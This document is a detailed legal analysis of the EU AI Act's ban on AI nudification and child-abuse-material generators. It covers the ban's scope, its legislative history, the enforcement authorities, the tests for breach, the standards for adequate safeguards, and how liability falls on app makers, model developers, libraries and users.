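# Penalties and enforcement of the EU ban on AI nudification

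## The ban and the law it belongs to

The EU ban on AI nudification prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It has applied across the European Union since 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it binds the companies that supply such systems as well as the organisations and professionals that use them. Older EU rules dealt mainly with the images rather than the tools that make them.

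### The tools, and the reasons for banning them

A nudification tool turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, such as a snapshot from a family gathering or a photo from social media, into a fake that shows the person naked or taking part in a sexual act. People circulate the fakes online and use them for blackmail, harassment and humiliation, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes tools ranging from apps that openly advertise that they can sexualise pictures of real people, and usually don't check for consent, to general-purpose software, such as face-swapping apps, that people can use for the same purpose.

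To measure the harm to politicians, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" and similar material. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or roughly one in six women MEPs. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The names, biographies or portraits of 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages that link directly to a nudification app. For 37 members, the search engine held only leftover entries, and the content may have been removed or may never have existed. These groups overlap. The audit cannot show how many private people are affected, since they are much harder to search for by name.

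Victims already had some legal protection. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets out what online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries must do about illegal content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data, including recognisable pictures. National criminal law covers some of the making and sharing of nudified images, though Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that it still varies widely between member states. Shultz and colleagues see three weaknesses in the EU rules: they take effect only after the harm, they depend on victims finding and reporting the images, and their strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small, often offshore sites.

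A ban on the tool takes effect earlier than the removal of images, and because a single app can make fakes of any number of people, closing it prevents more than taking down any one picture. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that created the ban, makes a similar point in its recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles), which describe these systems as enabling "abuse at scale". The recitals also give a second aim, to make clear to companies what they may and may not supply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, called removal after the event "not nearly enough" in the European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. However, a nudification app run from outside the EU may be as hard to reach as an offshore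 image site.

The main difficulty with banning nudification tools is that almost any capable image generator could produce a fake nude if its makers took no steps to prevent it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but thought it virtually impossible to guarantee that users would never get round such steps. They feared that liability for every conceivable misuse would heavily burden open-source developers, and they asked for a ban limited to systems without adequate safeguards. The final text largely does this. It applies to a supplier whose system is intended to produce such material, or whose system foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers may still build systems that are technically capable of generating images, video and audio.

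### Article 5 and its two new points

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys or machinery. Most of its rules allow a product onto the market if it meets certain conditions, but Article 5 lists practices that the EU forbids outright. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the original entries as manipulative, exploitative, social control or surveillance practices that inherently violate fundamental rights. One of them is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two more, as points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1).

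Point (ba) covers both adults and children. It forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that, without an identifiable person's consent, generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing that person's intimate parts or showing them engaged in sexually explicit activity. This includes a faked sexual recording in someone's voice. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the generation or manipulation itself, so a model who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not consented to an AI system putting her into a sex scene. The point does not cover pictures of invented people or cartoonish depictions.

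Point (bb) forbids the same three acts for AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It uses the definition of that material in Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's law against the sexual abuse of children. The ban applies regardless of consent and does not require an identifiable child. The European Parliament and Council meant it to cover wholly synthetic material as well as altered photographs. The one exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example when police generate such material in an investigation, or when testers check that a system refuses to generate it.

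Two further paragraphs, Article 5(1a) and (1b), narrow the ban on both supply and use, and determine most of what an authority has to prove. On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the two points apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so the ban applied to companies before the Commission had settled its interpretation.

### How the ban became law

The ban was an unlikely addition to the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, presented the Omnibus in November 2025 as a simplification of the AI Act. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The proposal did not change the list of prohibited practices. Several governments and several political groups in Parliament then pressed for additions on intimate deepfakes and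 child abuse material, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written during the negotiations. Around the turn of the year, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had also produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

The Council, where the national governments sit, and Parliament both proposed a ban in March 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council introduced it first, in a negotiating mandate aimed at "nudifier apps" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Parliament's position carried an equivalent prohibition centred on non-consensual intimate content. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the file through Parliament as rapporteur, told Irish Legal News that he had made sure the issue came into the Omnibus. The final text covers both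 kinds of material and spells out the conditions for a breach in more detail than either institution had proposed.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. On 16 June Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote covered the whole Omnibus, including the delays, so it doesn't reliably show how many members opposed the ban. The Council approved the text on 29 June. The EU's Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The EU institutions probably moved quickly partly because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August, and the postponement had to become law before then.

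Entry into force made the new points part of the AI Act, but nobody has to comply with them until they start to apply on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after publication. Press reports that describe the ban as "coming into force" in December are using the term loosely to mean this later date.

### Who is who in the AI Act

Liability under the ban depends on a few terms defined in *Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes in an official online edition. An imaginary case shows how they fit together. A small company in Lisbon builds a phone app around an image generator that someone else trained and offers the app for free under its own brand.

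The image generator is an AI model, the trained component that produces the images. If it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products, it is a general-purpose AI model, a category with its own rules. The app that a person opens and uses is the AI system. The ban is worded for systems, which matters a great deal to developers who release only a model.

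The Lisbon company is the provider. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it under its own name or trademark, either by placing it on the market or by putting it into service. The company places the app on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the app is free. If it had instead built the system for a single client and handed it over for first use, it would have put the system into service.

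Suppose a gossip website in Madrid uses the app to make fake nudes of an actress. The website is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. A teenager who uses the app at home on a classmate's photograph is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The teenager may well have committed a crime under national law, but the AI Act's ban on use does not cover the teenager's use.

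### Who enforces it

National market surveillance authorities, which check products and can order them corrected, restricted or withdrawn, enforce the ban by default. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead enforces it for two groups of systems: those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group (with some exceptions), and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates services as very large under the DSA when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities still supervise deployers of these systems outside the provider's group. Under the DSA, the Commission also supervises how the very large services handle risks on their own sites. In that role, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day of the ban for information about nudification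 apps on their services.

### Removing images and marking AI output

The new ban does not require anyone to take down a fake nude that is already online. Points (ba) and (bb) govern only the supply and use of AI systems, so an authority could force an app off the market while every picture it had made stayed where it was. Traces can also outlast their source. For example, Shultz and colleagues' audit of MEPs found 26 members in search entries for websites that had already disappeared. Providers do have to correct misuse that they observe or that people report to them, but the text refers to correcting the system.

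A victim who wants an image removed has to use the DSA, the GDPR or national law on privacy and image rights. The European Parliament and Council expressly left the national remedies untouched. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, also treats prevention under the AI Act and reporting under the DSA as separate matters. None of the EU instruments sets a fixed deadline for taking an image down, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours. A platform that offers its own image generator can breach the ban as a provider, but a platform that merely hosts the resulting pictures is responsible for them under other laws. Some coverage blurs this distinction, such as an Irish Legal News reference to fines for "platforms found to be in breach".

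The date has caused a second confusion because a grace period for a different duty in the AI Act ended on the same day, 2 December 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their text, sound, image and video output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. That duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had four more months to comply. According to Cuatrecasas, the length of the grace period was a late compromise between the Commission and the Council, which had wanted it to run until February 2027, and Parliament, which had wanted it to end on 2 November 2026.

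The marking rule and the ban have little in common apart from the date. Marking applies to a generated picture of a mountain as much as to one of a person. A mark lets software identify where a picture came from but doesn't affect whether the content is lawful, so a fake nude with a perfect machine-readable mark is still non-consensual intimate material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the penalty for failing to mark is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, while the penalty for breaching the ban is up to €35 million or 7%. The higher figure is usually the limit in each case.

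## What an authority must prove

An authority acting against a nudification tool must show that the tool makes material the ban covers, and that the company supplying it, or the organisation using it, meets the conditions in Article 5(1a).

A provider is in breach if making the banned material is the system's intended purpose. A provider whose system has another purpose is still in breach if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without being significantly modified, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer is in breach only if it uses a system in order to make the material. The same conditions apply to point (ba), on non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb), on child sexual abuse material.

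An authority does not have to find a victim to meet either provider test. It could build a case on the provider's own advertising, or on test runs with photographs of consenting adults. It also does not have to show that a provider with poor safeguards wanted its customers to make fake nudes.

### Realistic, identifiable and intimate

Point (ba) covers only realistic material. Under recital 12, material is realistic if it presents someone's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd. A photographic-looking nude of a minister standing on the moon would qualify. The body needn't match the minister's real one, which matters because a nudification tool always has to invent what is under the clothes. Cartoonish pictures and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban, however recognisable or humiliating they are.

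The new provisions don't define "identifiable". Under the GDPR, the word covers anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, for example by name, and authorities will probably start from that definition. A fake with the face cropped out could then still depict an identifiable person if a tattoo or caption reveals who it is.

Intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks, and bare female breasts, nipples or areolae. Sexually explicit activity also counts, so a fake video of a sex act can qualify even if it shows none of these parts. A realistic picture that shows neither is lawful under the AI Act. That includes many pictures people would find degrading, such as a fake picture of a colleague in ordinary underwear.

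Consent must come from the person in the picture. The user's word is not enough, even if the original photograph was public. There is one exception, for patients who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. Medical professionals may use AI systems that generate or alter nude depictions of these patients for diagnosis or treatment, if they comply with medical and data protection law. Other medical uses that expose intimate parts, such as anatomical simulations and mammograms, need the patient's explicit consent.

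Under Article 5(1b), altering a picture that was already intimate counts as manipulation only if the change exposes more of someone's intimate parts or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Replacing the background, adding a heading or raising the contrast does neither. Removing the blur from a censored nude probably does expose more.

Face-swapping is harder to fit into this wording. If a tool puts an actress's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video, the video shows no more nudity than before and the same sexual activity, so a provider could try to argue that Article 5(1b) exempts the tool. The better reading is probably that the tool has generated new material, because the actress now appears to be having sex in a video she was not in. The examples in recital 12 support this reading, since they are all minor edits that leave the same person in the picture. But recital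 14 describes the ban as limited to cases where a system increases "the level of nudity or explicitness", which gives some support to the provider's argument.

### Child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) applies regardless of consent, so neither a 16-year-old's agreement to a fake nude of herself nor a parent's agreement makes the system lawful. The exception for small edits doesn't apply to point (bb), because Article 5(1b) refers only to point (ba). Under the wording, even sharpening existing abuse images counts as manipulating them.

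The definition of child sexual abuse material in Directive 2011/93/EU covers live performances as well as recorded or generated material. It includes images of a child's sexual organs only if their purpose is primarily sexual, so it does not cover a genuine medical image.

The exception for police work and testing depends on a "without right" defence in national law, so a laboratory that tests systems cannot rely on the AI Act alone. It probably needs such a defence in each country where it works. Point (ba) has no matching exception for testers, but they can avoid the problem by using pictures of invented people or of adults who have agreed to the test.

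### Intended purpose

Article 3 of the AI Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, public statements and technical documentation. This is the easier of the two provider tests for an authority, because much of the evidence is on the provider's website. An advertisement that promises to undress any woman from one photograph is evidence of purpose, and a line in the terms of service forbidding misuse is unlikely to outweigh it.

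Providers can still supply systems designed to make realistic nudes of real adults. Under Recital 12, they should distribute these systems in a way that lets them reliably collect, and later demonstrate, the depicted person's consent, in compliance with the GDPR. A performer, for example, could lawfully use such a service to make synthetic pictures of herself. There is no comparable lawful route for child sexual abuse material, so the service would also have to prevent users from making it.

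### Foreseeable and reproducible results

Most image generators have an innocent purpose, so an authority has to use the second test for them. The authority examines the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions, and decides whether these make the banned material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A generator that was trained on large amounts of pornography and lets users upload a stranger's face would be an obvious candidate for meeting this test.

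Foreseeability is an objective standard, so a provider can't defend itself by saying it never considered misuse. After the Grok episode, few providers of a photo-editing chatbot could claim that nudification requests surprised them. The Article doesn't define "reproducible". It presumably means that someone who follows the same steps will get the same kind of result, which would exclude an image that nobody can produce again.

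The result must also be available without significant technical modification. Rewording a request doesn't modify the system, so a provider remains responsible for foreseeable tricks of that sort. Retraining the underlying model on thousands of nude photographs is a significant modification by almost any standard. Neither the Article nor the recitals set a threshold for steps between these two, such as deleting a filter from downloaded code or adding a small file that changes the model's style.

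### Which safeguards are adequate

Under Article 5(1a), safeguards must reliably prevent the banned material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards in recital 12 but do not require every provider to use all of them.

| Safeguard in recital 12 | How it works |
|---|---|
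| Data cleaning | The developer removes unsuitable pictures before training the model |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to turn down requests for banned material |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Built-in instructions steer the system, and limits restrict what it can return |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Software checks each request before the system carries it out |
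| Content classification and filtering | Software examines pictures for nudity, sexual activity or apparent minors and blocks them |
| Usage restrictions | The provider limits who may use a function, or for what |
| Abuse detection | The provider looks for suspicious patterns, such as one account making repeated attempts |
| Notice and action | People can report misuse, and the provider has to respond |

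A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it through a website, can also track misuse as it happens, within the limits of privacy law. A provider that gives its software away has fewer options. Recital 12 allows for this, since corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system, including how the provider released it.

To be adequate, preventive measures must both match the state of the art, meaning the best methods currently in use, and demonstrably either prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider that installs the same filter as its competitors can still fail if the filter works badly on its own system. The standard also rises as methods improve, so a filter that is adequate in December 2026 may not be a year later.

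"Demonstrably" is probably the most useful word here for an authority. The authority must still prove the breach, but a provider that has never tested its filters will struggle to rebut evidence that they fail. Test results, records of reported misuse and the dates of repairs are therefore likely to be central to any case.

Article 5(1a) requires the safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it. In practice, a general image generator can meet only the recital's softer standard, because no known filter stops everything.

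Neither version sets a numerical threshold, and it isn't obvious whether one should measure the share of attempts blocked or the number of fakes produced. A large service that blocked 99.9% of ten million monthly attempts would still produce 10,000 fakes, while a small app that blocked only 95% of 1,000 attempts would produce 50. The large service would do far more harm despite its better filter. An authority could reasonably expect more of it, because the safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, but the text doesn't specify how much more.

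### Use by a deployer

The only test for deployers is their purpose. An organisation is in breach if it uses an AI system to make the banned material, whether it chose a tool with no safeguards, bypassed another tool's safeguards, or misused a lawful product designed for something else.

This also protects deployers who use a poorly protected tool for a legitimate purpose. An advertising agency that makes car advertisements with such an image generator does not breach the ban, even if the generator's provider does. The same is true if the generator unexpectedly returns a nude of a well-known actress. Repeated accidents are less believable, and an authority would look at what staff typed, how often they tried and what they did with the results.

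### Five cases

The clearest case is a website marketed for undressing people in photographs. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an explainer on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how such services typically work. The user signs up with an email address, gets the first few pictures free and uploads an ordinary portrait, and nobody asks the person in it for permission. The sales pitch makes the intended purpose plain. The authority only needs to show what the site offers and that its operator supplies or uses the system in the EU. It doesn't need to assess filters or success rates.

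A second site offers the same service but makes users tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has agreed. The provider will say that its purpose is to make consensual nudes. But the box records only a claim by the uploader, who has a reason to lie. The provider does not obtain consent from the person depicted and cannot use the box to demonstrate it later. An authority could treat the box as a pretence and rely on intended purpose, or it could use the second test, since false ticks are foreseeable and the site has no adequate safeguard against them. Checking that the uploader is the person in the picture, for example with a live photograph, would provide much stronger evidence of consent. The provider would then be handling sensitive personal data, and would still have to exclude minors.

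A general image generator with filters is the most difficult of the five. Köver notes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, and that users can get round the blocks. To prove a breach, an authority would have to show that the bypass works repeatedly and needs no significant technical modification, and that the provider's defences are inadequate. Evidence that some users succeed is not enough. Comparison with similar products would help, particularly if a trick that competitors have blocked still works on this one. The provider's reaction would also be useful evidence, because correcting reported misuse is part of the test. A provider that blocks a simple trick within days of learning of it is in a much better position than one that leaves it working for months.

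If such a generator fails, Köver reads the ban as covering only the part of the system that produces the banned material. A chatbot could then keep answering questions with its image function switched off. This would be proportionate, although Article 5 refers to the AI system as a whole.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The ban covers systems, so an authority must first establish that the developer supplied a system and not merely a model. If it did, the developer's defence depends heavily on which safeguards it chose. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights, so every copy includes their effects, although further training can undo them. Filters that run alongside the model are easy to delete, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with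 the model on their own computers. The defence is weak if the published system makes fake nudes as soon as it is installed. A developer who removed sexual images from the training data has a strong defence against a claim based on someone else's extensive retraining, and the person who did the retraining may have to answer for the new version.

Developers also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, but they can publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one and warn users. The recital's reference to open-source releases suggests that these steps may be enough. Shultz and colleagues, who wanted the new rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as "gateway" sites that link to nudification apps, will probably find this part of the ban too weak.

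Clothes try-on apps are normally lawful, and recital 12 uses them as an example of a lawful product. They alter realistic pictures of identifiable people, but replacing a jacket with a coat exposes no intimate parts. Some swimwear and underwear leaves the buttocks bare, and bare buttocks are on the list of intimate parts, so an app that shows people in such garments needs their explicit consent. If users can also type their own instructions, such as a request for a transparent dress, the provider must meet the same safeguards standard as any other image generator.

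### A vague standard or a flexible one

Under the second provider test, a case can depend on what is foreseeable, significant, reasonable, adequate or sufficient. These are all matters of degree, and the penalties for misjudging them are among the highest in the AI Act. Critics can fairly object that a company should be able to tell in advance whether its product is legal. EU law also requires rules that carry punishment to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions.

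In February 2026, before the final text existed, some governments worried about the drafting. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful wording to avoid unintended consequences. Finland opposed additions that would complicate and delay the Omnibus, including new prohibitions, because they made the law less predictable for companies. Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to introduce a ban but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Because of their timing, these comments don't show how the governments judged the final standard.

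Uncertainty is likely to affect small and open-source developers most. Large companies can pay for lawyers and extensive testing, and the filters they adopt help determine what counts as the state of the art. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch objected to unlimited liability for open-source developers partly on the grounds that it would paralyse free research and leave the market to the corporations that already dominate it. The final text does not impose unlimited liability, but a small developer may still hesitate to publish a model if it cannot tell which modifications are "significant".

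There are good reasons not to write a more exact rule. A list of compulsory filters would soon be out of date, and a provider that installed them would have a defence even if they didn't work. The consent tick-box shows how easily a formal requirement can become empty. A single list would also have to fit both a website whose provider sees every request and a downloaded program whose provider sees none. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council defend the ban as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures for systems that have another purpose. A stricter standard, such as a guarantee that no user will ever succeed, would be clearer but would probably force most image generators off the market.

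On balance the flexible standard seems justified, though it creates doubt about general-purpose tools whose providers have made a serious effort. An authority would take a considerable risk by choosing one of these tools for its first fine. There is little doubt about dedicated nudification sites, which fail the intended purpose test whatever "adequate" means.

The European Commission's draft guidelines can reduce this doubt, though the final version may differ. They matter especially for cases that go to the AI Office, which will probably follow the Commission's reading. The draft complements existing guidelines on the other practices in Article 5. The Commission describes those as non-binding and says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively, and the same should hold for the new ones. A provider that follows the guidelines will have a good argument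 that it acted reasonably, but a court could still find its safeguards inadequate.

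## Who can be held liable: app makers, model developers, platforms and users

The ban applies to providers and deployers. A company's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so one firm can be the provider of its own chatbot, the deployer of a tool it bought, and neither for an app it only lists. Individuals can hold either role too, so a lone programmer who sells a nudification app is a provider.

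### One tool, from training to use

Suppose a company in Paris trains a general image model and publishes its weights for anyone to download. A developer in Tallinn fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of pornographic pictures. A company in Lisbon builds the fine-tuned model into a phone app that makes people in photographs appear naked. An app store lists the app, and a man in Vienna uses it on a picture of a colleague.

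| Link in the chain | Role under the AI Act | Does the ban apply? | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris company publishes the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | No, unless it also supplies a system | 3(3), 5(1), 53 |
| Tallinn developer publishes only fine-tuned weights | Usually none | Probably not | 3(3), 5(1) |
| Tallinn developer publishes a working program | Provider of an AI system | Yes, if the release is commercial | 3(3), 3(10), 5(1), 5(1a) |
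| Lisbon company sells the app | Provider of an AI system | Yes | 3(3), 5(1), 5(1a) |
| App store lists the app | Distributor at most | Probably not | 3(7), 3(9), 5(1) |
| Man in Vienna uses it privately | None | No | 3(4), 2(10), 5(1a) |
| Man in Vienna makes fakes for paying customers | Deployer | Yes | 3(4), 5(1), 5(1a) |

The Paris company does nothing unlawful by training the model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the developer releases the model or system, except for tests in real-world conditions. If the company publishes the weights, it takes on some duties as a model provider, but the ban does not apply to it. If it also opens a website where visitors type a request and get a picture, it is supplying an AI system under its own name and has to meet the same safeguards test as any other provider of an AI system.

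The Lisbon company is the easiest to hold liable because it chose the model, decided the app's purpose and put its name on the app. It cannot defend itself by saying that the ability to draw naked bodies came from Tallinn. If the licence from Paris forbids sexual uses, that doesn't help the company either, and may show that it had been warned.

Lisbon would also have a weak argument if it claimed that the ban doesn't apply because it launched the app in 2025. Placing on the market means the first supply in the EU, so Lisbon could say that its only relevant act came before the ban applied. But Article 111, which spares some older high-risk systems from new rules, expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected, and Köver describes the period before 2 December as time for companies to adapt their systems.

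The app store is in a different position because Lisbon, not the store, places the app on the market. A business that passes on someone else's system is a distributor, and Article 5 doesn't mention further distribution. The Act's detailed duties for distributors cover only high-risk systems. Article 2(5) also preserves the DSA's rules on when an intermediary is liable for what others supply, and a store's duties regarding the app come mainly from the DSA.

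Importers are more exposed to liability than distributors. Under Article 3(6), an importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of someone established outside the EU. Article 5(1) prohibits placing a banned system on the market and doesn't limit the prohibition to particular parties, so a Belgian firm that launches a foreign nudification app in the EU under its original brand is probably in breach. The firm could reply that recital 12 mentions only providers and deployers, but a recital can't create an exemption that the Article lacks. An authority might also try to treat an app store established in the EU as the importer of a foreign developer's app, but it would have to show that the store, rather than the developer using it, first supplied the app in the EU.

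### Why the ban covers systems and not models

Article 5(1) refers to "an AI system" throughout. The legislators named models where they meant to cover them, as in Article 2(1), which applies the Act to providers of AI systems and separately to those who place general-purpose AI models on the market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

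There are practical reasons for the distinction. The same weights can run with strict filters in one product and none in another, so an authority can't judge most safeguards until it sees the finished system. Supervision also differs, since the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models under Article 88, while national authorities supervise most systems. A ban on models would have disturbed that division and come close to the unlimited liability for open-source developers that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann warned against.

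The drawback is that the ban applies rather late in the supply chain. A model's training largely determines whether it can draw a convincing naked body, and only someone who trains the model can apply two of the safeguards in recital 12, data cleaning and refusal training. A developer who publishes only weights has no duty under the ban to apply either. The Lisbon company then has to make up for any missing safeguards with filters, or choose another model.

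The line between a model and a system is hard to draw for downloads. A file of weights alone is a model, while a program that installs with one click and shows an upload button is a system, even though it runs entirely on the user's computer. Many releases fall between the two, such as weights published with a short script for generating pictures from the command line. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and does not mention a graphical interface. An authority could reasonably argue that weights and a working script together meet that definition. A developer would answer that the script is only a demonstration and that other people build the actual products.

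### What the Act requires of model developers

Developers of general-purpose models have duties whether or not anyone misuses their models. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy on complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and assess and reduce those risks.

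Only some image models are general-purpose models. The rough indicator in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on such models is training that used more than 10²³ computing operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The model must also be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A large commercial image generator may well qualify. A small model trained only to undress people does not, so its developer has no duties under Article 53, and the ban does not apply until someone turns the model into a system.

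The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include early versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, which are widely used open image models.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a general-purpose model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, withholds information or supplies false information, refuses access to the model for an evaluation, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

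The Commission will probably not start with fines. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies and expects to use formal powers when these are not enough, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Article 101 can't replace the ban, because a model can meet every requirement of Article 53 and still produce fake nudes of real people. The Commission can't fine the Paris company under Article 101 merely because the Lisbon app produces such images. It could act if the Paris company had withheld required information about its model, and the Lisbon company, which builds on that model, could complain to the AI Office about this. If the model posed a systemic risk, the Commission could also examine how the Paris company had dealt with that risk.

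### Fine-tuned models and open-source licences

The Tallinn developer is the hardest person in the chain to classify. Fine-tuning can turn a model that draws poor nudes into one that draws convincing ones, and it needs little computing power. Many developers publish only a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes a model's output when a user loads the two together.

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they fall under Article 5. The ban therefore applies to a free, open-source nudification program, as it does to a paid one, if the developer has placed it on the market or put it into service. But Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, so it doesn't extend the ban to open weights.

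According to Köver, a person who makes targeted changes to an open model, such as removing its safeguards, is responsible for the modified system, which counts as a new development. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on the Swedish internet policy site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) would also treat someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people, or who makes a LoRA for that purpose, as a provider. But he thinks it far from obvious that the ban covers distributing weights alone.

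He seems right to doubt that the ban covers weights alone. If the Tallinn developer releases a program with the fine-tuned model inside it, that program is a system, and the ban covers it because of its purpose. If the developer releases only a LoRA, there is no system to prohibit. An authority could reply that the file has no other use, that its page shows sample pictures and recommended settings, and that users can run it within minutes with free software. These facts prove the developer's purpose, but the file is still only a component. A court would probably hesitate to interpret "system" so broadly in a provision with such heavy fines.

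The model duties don't fill this gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A LoRA typically needs a tiny fraction of that. The developer who adds the most harmful ability in the chain may therefore be covered by neither the ban nor the model duties. This supports the call by Shultz and colleagues for rules on the misuse of open-weight models.

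Hobbyists who give their programs away may fall outside the ban. Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, which can include giving a product away, for example to attract paying customers or show advertisements. It probably does not include posting a free program once and earning nothing from it, as a student might. The student could still put the program into service by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, but people who use it at home are not deployers. Few nudification services are likely to benefit from this gap, since most exist to make money.

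### Model libraries

Developers share models and add-ons through online libraries, the best known of which is Hugging Face. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, found that seven of the nine top image tools there would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, as Stan reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Only 3% of tools, evidently from a larger sample, had any moderation. The findings date from July, before the ban applied, so they don't show breaches of it, but they do show that people could make a fake nude without having to find an obscure website.

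A model library's role depends on what it offers. If it stores files that other people upload, it is an intermediary, and its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA). A file of model weights is not an AI system, so there may be no provider for an authority to pursue.

Some libraries also let developers publish a working demonstration, where visitors upload a picture and get a result in their browser. The demonstration is an AI system that runs on the library's storage and computing power. Its provider is the developer who set it up under their own name, if the activity is commercial. If the library builds its own image tool around an uploaded model and offers it under its own brand, the library becomes the provider, even though a user trained the model.

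In an intermediate case, a library might run uploaded models on its own servers, charge for each picture and choose which models to feature, while displaying each developer's name. It would then have far more control than a file store. Whether the system carries the library's name or the developer's would be important evidence, but an authority would probably also consider who set the terms of use and who could add a filter.

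### Resellers, rebranders and companies that modify a system

Many companies sell access to models that others trained. A customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) over the internet and receives a picture in return. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), Microsoft is the provider of its Copilot assistant and of Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models from OpenAI. A company that rolls out Copilot for its employees' daily work is a deployer.

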